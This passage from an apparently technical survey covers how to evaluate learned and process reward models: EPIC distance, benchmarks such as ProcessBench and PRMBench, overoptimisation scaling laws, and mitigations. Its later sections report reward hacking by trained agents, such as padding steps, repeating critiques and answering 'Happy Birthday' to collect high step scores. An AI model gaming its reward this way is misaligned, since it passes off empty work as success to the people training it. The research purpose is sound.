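|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out loss by situation | Labels kept out of training | Overfitting, poor predictions for rare events | Mistakes common to all labels, situations nobody labelled |
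| Altered scenes | A way to edit scenes | Reliance on incidental features | Shortcuts nobody suspected |
| Distance between rewards | A trusted reward to compare with | Differences that don't affect present behaviour | Errors on transitions outside the sample |
| A fresh agent | A full training run and someone to judge it | Errors that an agent can exploit | Errors that matter only in a different environment |

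The average loss over a whole test set mostly reflects the common situations. Suppose 1,000 test frames include 20 close to an apple, 50 close to the edge and 930 close to neither. One model has mean squared errors of 0.3, 0.01 and 0.001 in these three groups, for an overall loss of 0.0074. Another has 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01, for an overall loss of 0.0102. The first model has the lower overall loss even though it is nearly useless around apples. Reporting the three losses separately avoids this problem, but the rare group needs enough independent events. If a test set contains ten eaten apples and the model recognises them all, it could still miss a quarter of apples in general.

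To test a model on altered scenes, the designer changes one thing in a scene and writes down beforehand what the model should predict. Removing the apple from a frame should lower the prediction to 0, and repainting the wall should leave it unchanged. In the grid that Michaud and colleagues studied, deleting the goal block exposed a shortcut that normal data could not have shown. It is best to include both changes that alter the true reward and changes that don't, because a model that reacts to any edit could pass a test made only of the first kind.

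### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Two reward functions can assign quite different rewards and still lead to the same best policy. For instance, multiplying every reward by a positive constant leaves the best policy unchanged. So does *potential shaping*, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to each reward, where $\Phi$ is any bounded function of the state. Over an endless episode, these terms cancel except for one that depends on the starting state.

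Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), the distance that Tien and colleagues used, to disregard both kinds of change. It first removes any shaping by converting each reward to a standard form,

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\bigl[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\bigr]$$

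where $S$, $S'$ and $A$ are states and actions drawn at random. It then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two standard forms over a chosen sample of transitions, and the distance is

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

This is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

In an example room with a left and a right half, the true reward is 1 for each step that ends on the right. A learned reward adds a shaping term to the true reward, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and a potential of 1 on the right and 0 on the left.

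| Transition | True reward | Learned reward | Standard form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left to left | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Left to right | 1 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| Right to left | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Right to right | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The raw rewards have a correlation of 0.88, which would give a distance of 0.24. The standard forms are identical, so the EPIC distance is 0, as it should be for rewards with the same best policy.

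Gleave and colleagues proved that a small distance limits the regret:

$$\text{regret} \;\le\; \frac{16\,K\,\|R\|_2}{1-\gamma}\,D$$

Here $\|R\|_2$ is the typical size of the true reward. $K$ measures how well the sample covers the behaviour of the two best policies. It is at least the largest ratio of a transition's frequency under either policy to its share of the sample. The bound is loose. If every true reward is 1 or −1, $\gamma$ is 0.99 and $K$ is 1, a distance of 0.125 allows a regret of 200, which is the worst possible.

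Their experiments are more encouraging. In a simulated maze, an agent has to get round a wall to reach a goal. The researchers compared several learned rewards with the true one, then trained new agents on each, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved.

| Reward | Distance, random behaviour | Distance, expert behaviour | Distance, mixture | Return, original maze | Return, moved wall |
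|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Fitted to labels of single transitions | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Fitted to comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Inferred from demonstrations | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The distance separates good rewards from bad ones, even in a maze the models weren't trained on. It doesn't settle finer questions, such as whether the labels or the comparisons gave the better model. All the labels came from a program with access to the true reward, so this experiment doesn't test the effect of human error.

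The researchers designed the "Mirage" reward to be misleading. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot, where it is higher than at the goal. Random and expert behaviour seldom reach that spot, so the reward looks almost perfect on both samples, and the problem shows up only on the mixture. The recommendation is therefore to sample all plausible transitions, including those that beginners and experts both rarely produce.

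Later papers criticised EPIC because its standard form needs the reward for jumps between randomly chosen states, and most of those jumps are impossible. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, give the example of a grid of 100 squares. The grid has at least 10,000 pairs of start and end squares, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 different moves. A network's output for the other 96% is close to arbitrary. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) had already raised this objection and proposed a distance that relies on more realistic transitions. Nyanhongo and colleagues instead add terms to the standard form so that it tolerates a sparse sample of transitions.

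Agreement on impossible moves can also hide disagreement on possible ones. Leaving the standard form aside, suppose two rewards are each 1 on half the moves and −1 on the other half, and they agree on 9,600 impossible moves but are opposite on the 400 possible ones. Their correlation is 0.92 and their distance is only 0.2, although an agent trained on one would learn to do the opposite of what the other rewards. Roughly, a distance is "sound" if a small value guarantees that the agent loses only a small part of the return it could have achieved. *STARC* (2023) proves that no distance built like EPIC is sound. The alternatives it proposes are sound, but they require estimates of long-run value in the environment, which can take almost as much computation as training an agent.

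More fundamentally, EPIC needs a trusted reward to compare with, which doesn't exist outside a simulator. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing reward models trained with different methods or data, on the theory that a large group of similar models is more likely to be right. This is reasonable only if the models make independent errors, which is unlikely if they all learned from the same annotators.

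### Training a fresh agent

Researchers often judge a reward model by the agent that trained alongside it. This can be misleading, because that agent learned from a series of changing reward models, and the final one may be accurate only around the agent's final behaviour. In the maze experiment, the agent trained alongside the reward inferred from demonstrations had a return of −5.4, while a new agent trained on the finished reward had a return of −27.3.

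McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, studied this with simulated comparisons. They trained a reward model and an agent together, froze the reward model, and trained a new agent on it from random starting weights. The main task was making a simulated animal run. The more training the first agent received between rounds of comparisons, the better it ran, but the worse the new agents did. With a total of 8 million training steps, almost all the compared behaviour was good, while with 1 million it covered the whole range of quality. A new agent begins by flailing. McKinney and colleagues hypothesise that comparisons of mostly good behaviour gave the reward model little information about how to get from flailing to running. They didn't see the same trend in a small grid world.

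Chance affected the results in another grid world, where the agent should stay in the lower of two rooms joined by a narrow gap. The first agent rarely visited the upper room, so the data hardly constrained the reward there. With a single reward network, some new agents did better than the first agent, but nearly as many did much worse and earned almost no reward. With an average of five networks, every new agent did at least as well as the first.

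Averaging the predictions of several networks helps because it shrinks false peaks. Suppose the errors on 200 unvisited squares scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 4. The largest error will typically be about 11, above the true maximum reward of 10, so the new agent heads for that square. If five networks err independently, their average error has a standard deviation of 1.8, and the largest is about 4.9, too low to draw the agent away from the true maximum. Networks trained on the same labels share some of their errors, so the benefit will be smaller in practice.

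When a new agent fails, the cause may be the training algorithm rather than the reward. To tell which, a designer can do much as Tien and colleagues did and check whether the reward model scores the failed behaviour above a good demonstration. If it doesn't, the algorithm failed to find the behaviour that the reward model scores highly, and the designer has to repeat the test with a better algorithm.

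A successful agent is not conclusive either. Gleave and colleagues describe a user who prefers outcome A to B and B to C, and a model that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The agent goes to A and looks faultless until something blocks the way to A, when it goes to C, the worst of the three. Trying the agent in deliberately altered environments, with the best outcome out of reach, would expose the error. (The planner in the apple project carried no policy over from earlier training, so each of its episodes already tested the finished reward model with something like a fresh agent.)

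### Benchmarks for process reward models

For written reasoning, published benchmarks provide some of these tests. ProcessBench is a held-out test of whether a model can find the first error in a solution. It has 3,400 solutions, written by twelve language models, to problems ranging from school exercises to olympiads. *PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) is closer to a test with altered scenes, because it used GPT-4o to insert eight kinds of fault into correct solutions from PRM800K, including contradictions, missing conditions and circular arguments. A ninth category contains only correct solutions and tests whether a model accepts different ways of solving the same problem. The benchmark has 6,216 problems and 83,456 step labels. Its score is the average of an F1 for faulty reasoning and an F1 for correct reasoning. Volunteers checked a tenth of the items and judged over 92% of the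 alterations sound, so a few per cent of the test is probably wrong.

Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *GPRM*, report scores on both benchmarks. The human score comes from Song and colleagues.

| Model | ProcessBench (F1) | PRMBench |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd, 7B | 31.5 | 47.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7B, trained on PRM800K | 56.5 | 58.3 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 61.9 | 66.8 |
| GenPRM, 7B | 74.3 | 67.4 |
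| GPRM, 4B | 74.3 | 73.9 |
| GPRM, 14B | 75.8 | 74.6 |
| o1-mini, prompted | 87.9 | 68.8 |
| People | | 83.8 |

GPRM writes an analysis before each verdict. Its input includes the step being judged, its own earlier verdicts and all the later steps, which help it identify a detour that turns out well. During a step-by-step search, the later steps don't exist yet, so each candidate has to be completed before GPRM can score it.

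The GPRM paper's main claim is a lead of 5.4 points over strong baselines on ProcessBench. In its own table, the lead over GenPRM is only 1.5 points, and Duan and colleagues had already reported 75.0 for their model. GPRM may also have an advantage on PRMBench because its final training stage used examples from PRM800K, the source of the benchmark's solutions. Pisano and Navigli exclude models trained on PRM800K from this test for that reason. The effect is probably small, since the 4-billion-parameter version scored 72.9 before that stage and 73.9 after.

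The general reasoning model o1-mini, released in 2024 and not specially trained for the task, beats every dedicated model in the table on ProcessBench. The table contains no frontier model from 2026, so it doesn't show how well the best current systems would do. On PRMBench, o1-mini does worse than GPRM, but Song and colleagues tested o1-mini on only 394 items to save money.

A low score on PRMBench isn't always a fault in the reward model. One category tests whether a model penalises redundant steps. A 72-billion-parameter process reward model from the Qwen family scores 50.4 in this category, while people score 80.2. But a redundant step is still correct, so if the training labels counted such steps as positive, the model should have learned to give them a high reward.

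Small differences between published scores may also come from the scoring rules. A process reward model outputs a number, and evaluators must choose the threshold below which a step counts as wrong. For example, a model might find 30% of errors and accept 90% of correct solutions at a threshold of 0.5, but find 60% and accept 75% at 0.8. Its F1 would rise from 45 to 67 without any change to the model. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) explains that the usual protocol for VisualProcessBench, a test of reasoning about images, picks the threshold that gives each model its highest F1. On ProcessBench, *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) chose among several scoring methods for some of the models it compared. In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026), scoring each step by its own words instead of by everything written so far raised the F1 for every method tested. Comparisons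 are fair only if all models get the same choice of scoring rules, preferably made on data outside the final test.

Newer benchmarks go beyond mathematics or sort errors differently. *Socratic-PRMBench* (2025) groups its cases by reasoning pattern. Agent Error Bench tests whether a model can find the earliest mistake in a record of an agent's actions. The larger GPRM model finds it 54% of the time, against 45% for the best method based on GPT-4.1. These scores suggest that judging agents is still much harder than judging mathematics.

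### Whether the scores predict anything useful

In Zhang, Zheng and colleagues' comparison of label sources, F1 on ProcessBench was a poor guide to how well process reward models picked the best of eight solutions. The four models differed widely in F1 but hardly at all in picking solutions, where the one with the highest F1 came third. Song and colleagues also found a "significant inconsistency" between step-level and outcome-level evaluation.

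ProcessBench's data help to explain this. Among sampled solutions with the right final answer, 3.5% contain a faulty step on the school problems of GSM8K, but 51.8% do on the olympiad-level problems of Omni-MATH. If one of eight candidates reaches the right answer through a faulty step and the other seven reach wrong answers, a perfect judge of steps rejects all eight and has to guess, whereas a model that merely recognises plausible answers may pick the right one. Testing a reward model by having it choose the best of several answers can therefore penalise the skill that ProcessBench measures. The two scores measure different abilities, and a designer who wants valid reasoning should give more weight to the step-level score.

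Results for agents are somewhat better. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), which covers tool-using agents, models that judged individual steps more accurately also judged final success more accurately. Adding step scores to a prediction of final success improved the choice among several attempts, but every practical method still fell far short of a perfect selector, which would have succeeded on 77.4% of the tasks.

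The largest comparison, *RewardBench 2* (2025), examined 113 general reward models that score whole answers. It found that benchmark scores strongly predicted success at choosing the best of several answers. For reinforcement learning, it also mattered whether the reward model and the policy came from the same family of language models, which a benchmark score can't reflect because it measures only the reward model. A benchmark is therefore a sensible way to discard weak candidates, but to choose among the rest, a designer needs labelled solutions from the policy that the reward model will score.

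## Training an agent on the learned reward

A reward model that passes its tests still makes errors, and they matter more once an agent trains on its predictions. Training makes high-scoring behaviours more frequent, whether they score well because they are good or because the model overestimates them. The highest-scoring behaviours are usually both good to some extent and overestimated.

### Why the best-scoring candidate disappoints

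Suppose the true rewards of the candidate behaviours follow a standard normal distribution (a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), and so do the model's errors, independently. The predicted reward is the sum of the two, with a standard deviation of 1.41. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.5, so the best of 100 candidates has a predicted reward of about 2.5 × 1.41 = 3.5. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the rule for its true reward $X$ when the prediction is $\hat x$ and the error is $Z$:

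$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat x] = \hat x\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

If the true rewards and the model's errors have equal variances, the chosen candidate's expected true reward is half its predicted reward, or about 1.8. The model is right on average over all the candidates, but it overestimates the chosen one by about 1.8. Choosing by true reward would have given 2.5. If the errors were twice as large, the chosen candidate's predicted reward would be 5.6 and its true reward 1.1.

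Errors of this kind make the search less effective, but they never make it harmful to search more candidates. With 10,000 candidates, the predicted reward rises to 5.4 and the true reward to 2.7.

Real errors are less regular, and even a short search can lower accuracy. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* used several process reward models to pick one of eight solutions to each problem from four mathematics tests. The Math-Shepherd model's choices were right 71.9% of the time on average, while a perfect selector would have reached 81.8%. The language model was right 72.7% of the time when it gave a single answer, choosing the most probable word at every point. Sampled solutions are more random than that single answer, which may partly explain why Math-Shepherd's choices were right less often.

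The shape of the error distribution matters as well as its width. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers an agent that accepts only behaviour with a predicted reward above some threshold. It proves that if the errors are independent of the true reward and have a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually brings the expected true reward back to the average of all behaviour. This happens because a very high prediction then nearly always comes from one enormous error, so it carries no information about the true reward. If the errors are independent and light-tailed, the expected true reward keeps rising with the threshold, as in the example with normal distributions.

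Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models that score whole answers. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one model's scores for random text were ambiguous. Bounded rewards can't have heavy tails. A classifier that labels transitions good, neutral or unsafe gives bounded rewards, which always lie between −10 and 1 in the room with the trap, but a network trained by regression may have no such limit. Even bounded rewards can add up to a large total if the agent can lengthen the episode.

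### The measured rise and fall

Gao and colleagues measured what happens as an agent keeps optimising against a learned reward. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model to label 100,000 comparisons between answers. They trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these comparisons, then optimised a language model against each smaller model and tracked the gold score. The smaller models were trained on comparisons of whole answers, so the exact curves may not carry over to models trained on labels of single transitions.

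The gold score first rose and then fell, while the score from the small model kept rising. For choosing the best of $n$ answers, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new policy and the original one, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, for example, the score peaks at 1.0 when $d$ is 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers, and returns to zero when $d$ is 4. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve with $\log d$ in place of the last $d$. Larger reward models and more comparisons led to better gold scores. A policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion, although one might expect a more capable policy to exploit the errors sooner.

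Independent, normally distributed errors in the learned reward can't make the true reward fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the training data, where the visit-frequency bound allows the average error to grow. For example, if longer answers were always better in the labelled data, the reward model may keep rewarding length even after it stops improving the answers.

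Later studies found the same pattern but changed the advice that follows from it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a policy should move for a given amount of data. In their theory, the best achievable gain grows in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted divergence from the original policy. The reason for the logarithm is that $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, and the best of many normally distributed rewards grows very slowly with their number. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons only doubles $\log M$, so it justifies about twice the divergence and raises the limit on the gain by about 40%.

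In experiments over that range, with a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold standard, the square root of $\log M$ fitted the peak gains closely. Plain $\log M$ fitted almost as well, so the evidence is stronger for slow growth than for the exact formula. Aouad and colleagues selected and reweighted sampled answers without training a policy or using human labels.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found that a more accurate reward model can train a worse policy. The reward models were language models that judged which of two stories was better. Some reasoned in writing before giving a verdict, and others gave only the verdict. The reasoning judges agreed more often with a gold judge on a fixed set of stories, but in seven of eight matched settings the verdict-only judges trained policies that reached a higher peak rating from the gold judge. When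 the judges and policy each had 4 billion parameters, the policy trained with the reasoning judge peaked at a gold rating of 803 and fell to 501 by step 460, while the policy trained with the verdict-only judge peaked at 961.

The gold judge was a verdict-only model trained in the same way as the verdict-only judges, which may have favoured them. A small follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive. The study is therefore stronger evidence against choosing a reward model by accuracy alone than in favour of verdict-only judges.

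### Rewards that add up

Reinforcement learning adds up the rewards for each step, so an agent can also earn more by taking more steps. Ten steps scored 0.9 each total 9.0, while five total 4.5. If an argument fits into five steps, the agent can double its reward by splitting each step in two or restating it, much as the agent that paced in front of the goal collected praise for progress. Every score may still be correct, since a restatement contains no mistake.

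Averaging the scores removes the reward for length, but padding can still raise the average. Steps scored 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 average 0.70, and adding five harmless restatements scored 0.95 raises the average to 0.86. The minimum score is 0.3 with or without the restatements, and in the example of ten and five good steps it is 0.9 in both cases.

Padding has appeared in several training runs. *ScalePRM* tried a reward that weighted the average step score at 40% and a verdict on the whole solution at 60%, and both the reward and the number of steps rose steadily. Under a different design with no penalty on the number of steps, solutions instead shrank to a single step. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model learned to write critiques and received a process reward when they resembled human ones. Late in training it repeated identical critiques, so the process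 reward rose while the reward for correct final judgements fell. In response, the researchers instructed the language model that measured the resemblance to check for repetition first.

### Crediting the weakest step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, replaced the sum with the minimum. If $w$ is the step with the lowest score in a solution of $n$ steps, the return from step $t$ is

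$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

The weakest step and the steps before it share responsibility for the weakness, and later steps bear none. Suppose a reward model scores four steps as follows, and the third contains a mistake.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.7 |
| Return with the sum | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
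| Return with the minimum | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |

Under the sum, even the wrong step has a positive return, because a good step follows it. The opening steps have the highest returns, even though the solution fails. Cheng and colleagues found that their model learned under the sum to write introductory thoughts, which scored well, without ever solving the problem.

They trained their reward model on the human labels in PRM800K. They then trained three language models on about 8,000 MATH problems and compared three sources of reward: the reward model's step scores alone, a check of the final answer on every problem, and the step scores plus an answer check on a tenth of the problems. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics tests. Every run with step scores used the minimum.

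| Language model | Before training | Step scores | Answer checks | Step scores and some answer checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

When Qwen2.5-Math models were trained on the sum of the step scores, training collapsed at training step 25, and by step 80 average accuracy was around 30%, well below its starting value. Training on the minimum step score instead stayed stable for more than 200 training steps. Runs with step scores also needed only about 30% as many training steps as runs with answer checks alone to reach the same accuracy on MATH problems.

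The 53.3 needs some caution because most of the lead comes from one test, AMC23, where the combined method scored 82.5 and the other two scored 60.0. On the remaining four tests, all three methods average between 45 and 46. The 49.3 also looks like a mistake, since its five listed scores average 48.3. On the other two language models, adding the answer checks gained two to three points over step scores alone, which is probably a fairer estimate of the checks' value.

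Scoring a reply by its lowest step score delayed reward hacking but didn't prevent it. In every run that used step scores alone, Cheng and colleagues saw the reward keep rising after training step 270 while the share of correct answers dropped sharply. The agent had learned to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. Such a reply contains no wrong step, so its lowest score is high, and the reward model reads from left to right, so its score can't reflect that no solution will follow. The table doesn't show the drop in correct answers because it reports the best saved version of each model.

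Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, report a more extreme failure. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on AIME competition problems, using only process reward models for reward. Predicted rewards rose above 0.9 while accuracy stayed below 4%, and they attribute 43% of the increase to style. Training with a reward model that scored each solution by its lowest-scoring step led to nearly empty answers. Training with another, which used the score of the last step, led to elaborate but faulty ones.

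A language model this small rarely solves AIME problems, so there was little correct work to reinforce. Rad and colleagues make the general point that this kind of training can only strengthen solutions the policy already sometimes produces. Cheng and colleagues used problems within their models' reach, and accuracy improved for many steps before the hacking began. An agent is probably more likely to begin by exploiting the reward model's errors if the intended behaviour is beyond its ability.

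### Limiting how far the policy moves

The most common safeguard is a penalty for leaving a *reference policy*, usually the policy before training:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r] - \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the predicted reward, $\pi$ the new policy and $\pi_0$ the reference policy. The penalty keeps the agent closer to familiar behaviour, where the reward model is more accurate. It also discourages improvements that require unfamiliar behaviour, and a larger $\beta$ strengthens both effects. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked like early stopping. At a given distance from the reference policy, the gold score was the same with and without it, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings. Cheng and colleagues used a small such penalty, and their agent still learned to write empty answers.

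When reward errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can exploit them while incurring very little divergence penalty. Suppose one in a million answers from the reference policy has an average true reward but a mistaken predicted reward of 10,000. A policy that gives this answer 1% of the time raises its average predicted reward by about 100, while its true reward doesn't change. The divergence is only 0.08, compared with 3.6 for choosing the best of 100 answers. The penalty Huang and colleagues proposed increases much more, because it is based on the coverage coefficient, which rises from 1 to about 101. But it would penalise an equally rare answer just as heavily if that answer were excellent.

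Neither penalty helps when the learned reward is wrong about ordinary behaviour. If the labellers overlooked a common mistake of the reference policy, an agent can keep making it, or make it somewhat more often, with little penalty.

Early stopping requires no change to the training, but it does require a measure of true reward that the agent isn't trained on. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained a language model on medical questions, using a checklist of criteria as the reward. The model's score on a separate test peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while its training score rose to 72%. The decline could not have been detected from the training score alone.

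Finding the peak takes many trusted labels. To distinguish a success rate of 31% from one of 28% by two standard errors, people would have to judge about 1,850 independent answers at each check. The checks also have to be frequent, since accuracy collapsed within five updates in one of Cheng and colleagues' runs. Stopping at the peak doesn't recover the effort wasted before it. If the same people label both the training data and the checks, a mistake they all make is counted as success in both.

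### Lowering the reward where networks disagree

An ensemble lets the agent be cautious more selectively, by penalizing steps on which the networks disagree. If four networks score a step 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and −0.6, the mean is 0.5 and the minimum is −0.6. An agent that uses the mean prefers this step to a familiar one that all four score 0.2, while an agent that uses the minimum prefers the familiar step. (This is the minimum over networks for one step, whereas Cheng and colleagues take the minimum over the steps of a solution.) Subtracting one standard deviation from the mean is a compromise, which gives the disputed step −0.14.

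Taking the minimum of the four scores protects the agent if the fourth network is right about the danger. If the other three are right, the agent misses a good step. This will happen most often with new behaviour, where the networks have the least data in common. Scoring also takes four times as much computation as using one network, unless the networks share most of their layers.

In the example of the 100 candidates, shared errors reduce the benefit of averaging. The candidate chosen using a single network was truly worth about 1.8. Averaging four networks with independent errors raises this to 2.2. If half of each network's error variance is common to all four, the value rises only to 2.0, and adding more networks can't raise it above 2.05. Taking the minimum doesn't remove shared errors either. If every network has learned from the same labels that a hidden spill is "good", all four give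 it 0.9, so the minimum is also 0.9.

Aouad and colleagues cite earlier studies as evidence that pessimism and ensembles can reduce over-optimisation. One is *Helping or Herding? Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but Do Not Eliminate Reward Hacking*, by Eisenstein and colleagues.

### Fresh labels and checked outcomes

New labels on the agent's current behaviour can correct errors that all the networks share because of missing data, much as ReQueST's reward-maximising queries do. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit by assuming that the agent covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each. In their formula for reinforcement learning, this adds

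$$\beta\,d\,\log k$$

to the final gold score. Two stages add $0.69\,\beta d$, four add $1.39\,\beta d$ and eight add $2.08\,\beta d$. If every stage needs the same number of labels, the last four stages together add only as much as the second one did. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also describes diminishing gains, citing the same analysis. The formula is an extrapolation, and Gao and colleagues left its assumptions for later work to test.

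Fresh labels don't eliminate the ordinary inefficiency caused by noisy predictions, and they can't correct what people consistently misjudge. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without actually grasping it. More labels from the same camera angle would have kept rewarding this behavior. More labels also don't help when people reward something other than the intended goal, such as when they praise progress.

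An outcome check can catch such mistakes because its information doesn't come from the labellers. Scales would reveal the hidden spill, and comparison with the known answer would show that "Happy Birthday" is wrong. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, known answers to about 800 problems were enough to keep training stable. Outcomes are easy to check for arithmetic but hard to check for a proof, a conversation or a tidy kitchen. A check also misses anything it doesn't measure, so an agent can still collect reward for a right answer with faulty steps, or exploit a flaw in how the reward uses correct predictions, as the apple-eating agent did with its bonus.

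The run that collapsed within five updates included answer checks. Cheng and colleagues had doubled the weight of the step scores, and the agent began producing long, repetitive solutions that ended in the right answer. These solutions passed the check, which reinforced the repetition. When the researchers gave such solutions no reward, the agent learned forms of repetition that their detector missed. Rad and colleagues note that a checker's error rates can also drift as the policy changes, so a check that was reliable at the start of training needs retesting on the agent's later solutions.
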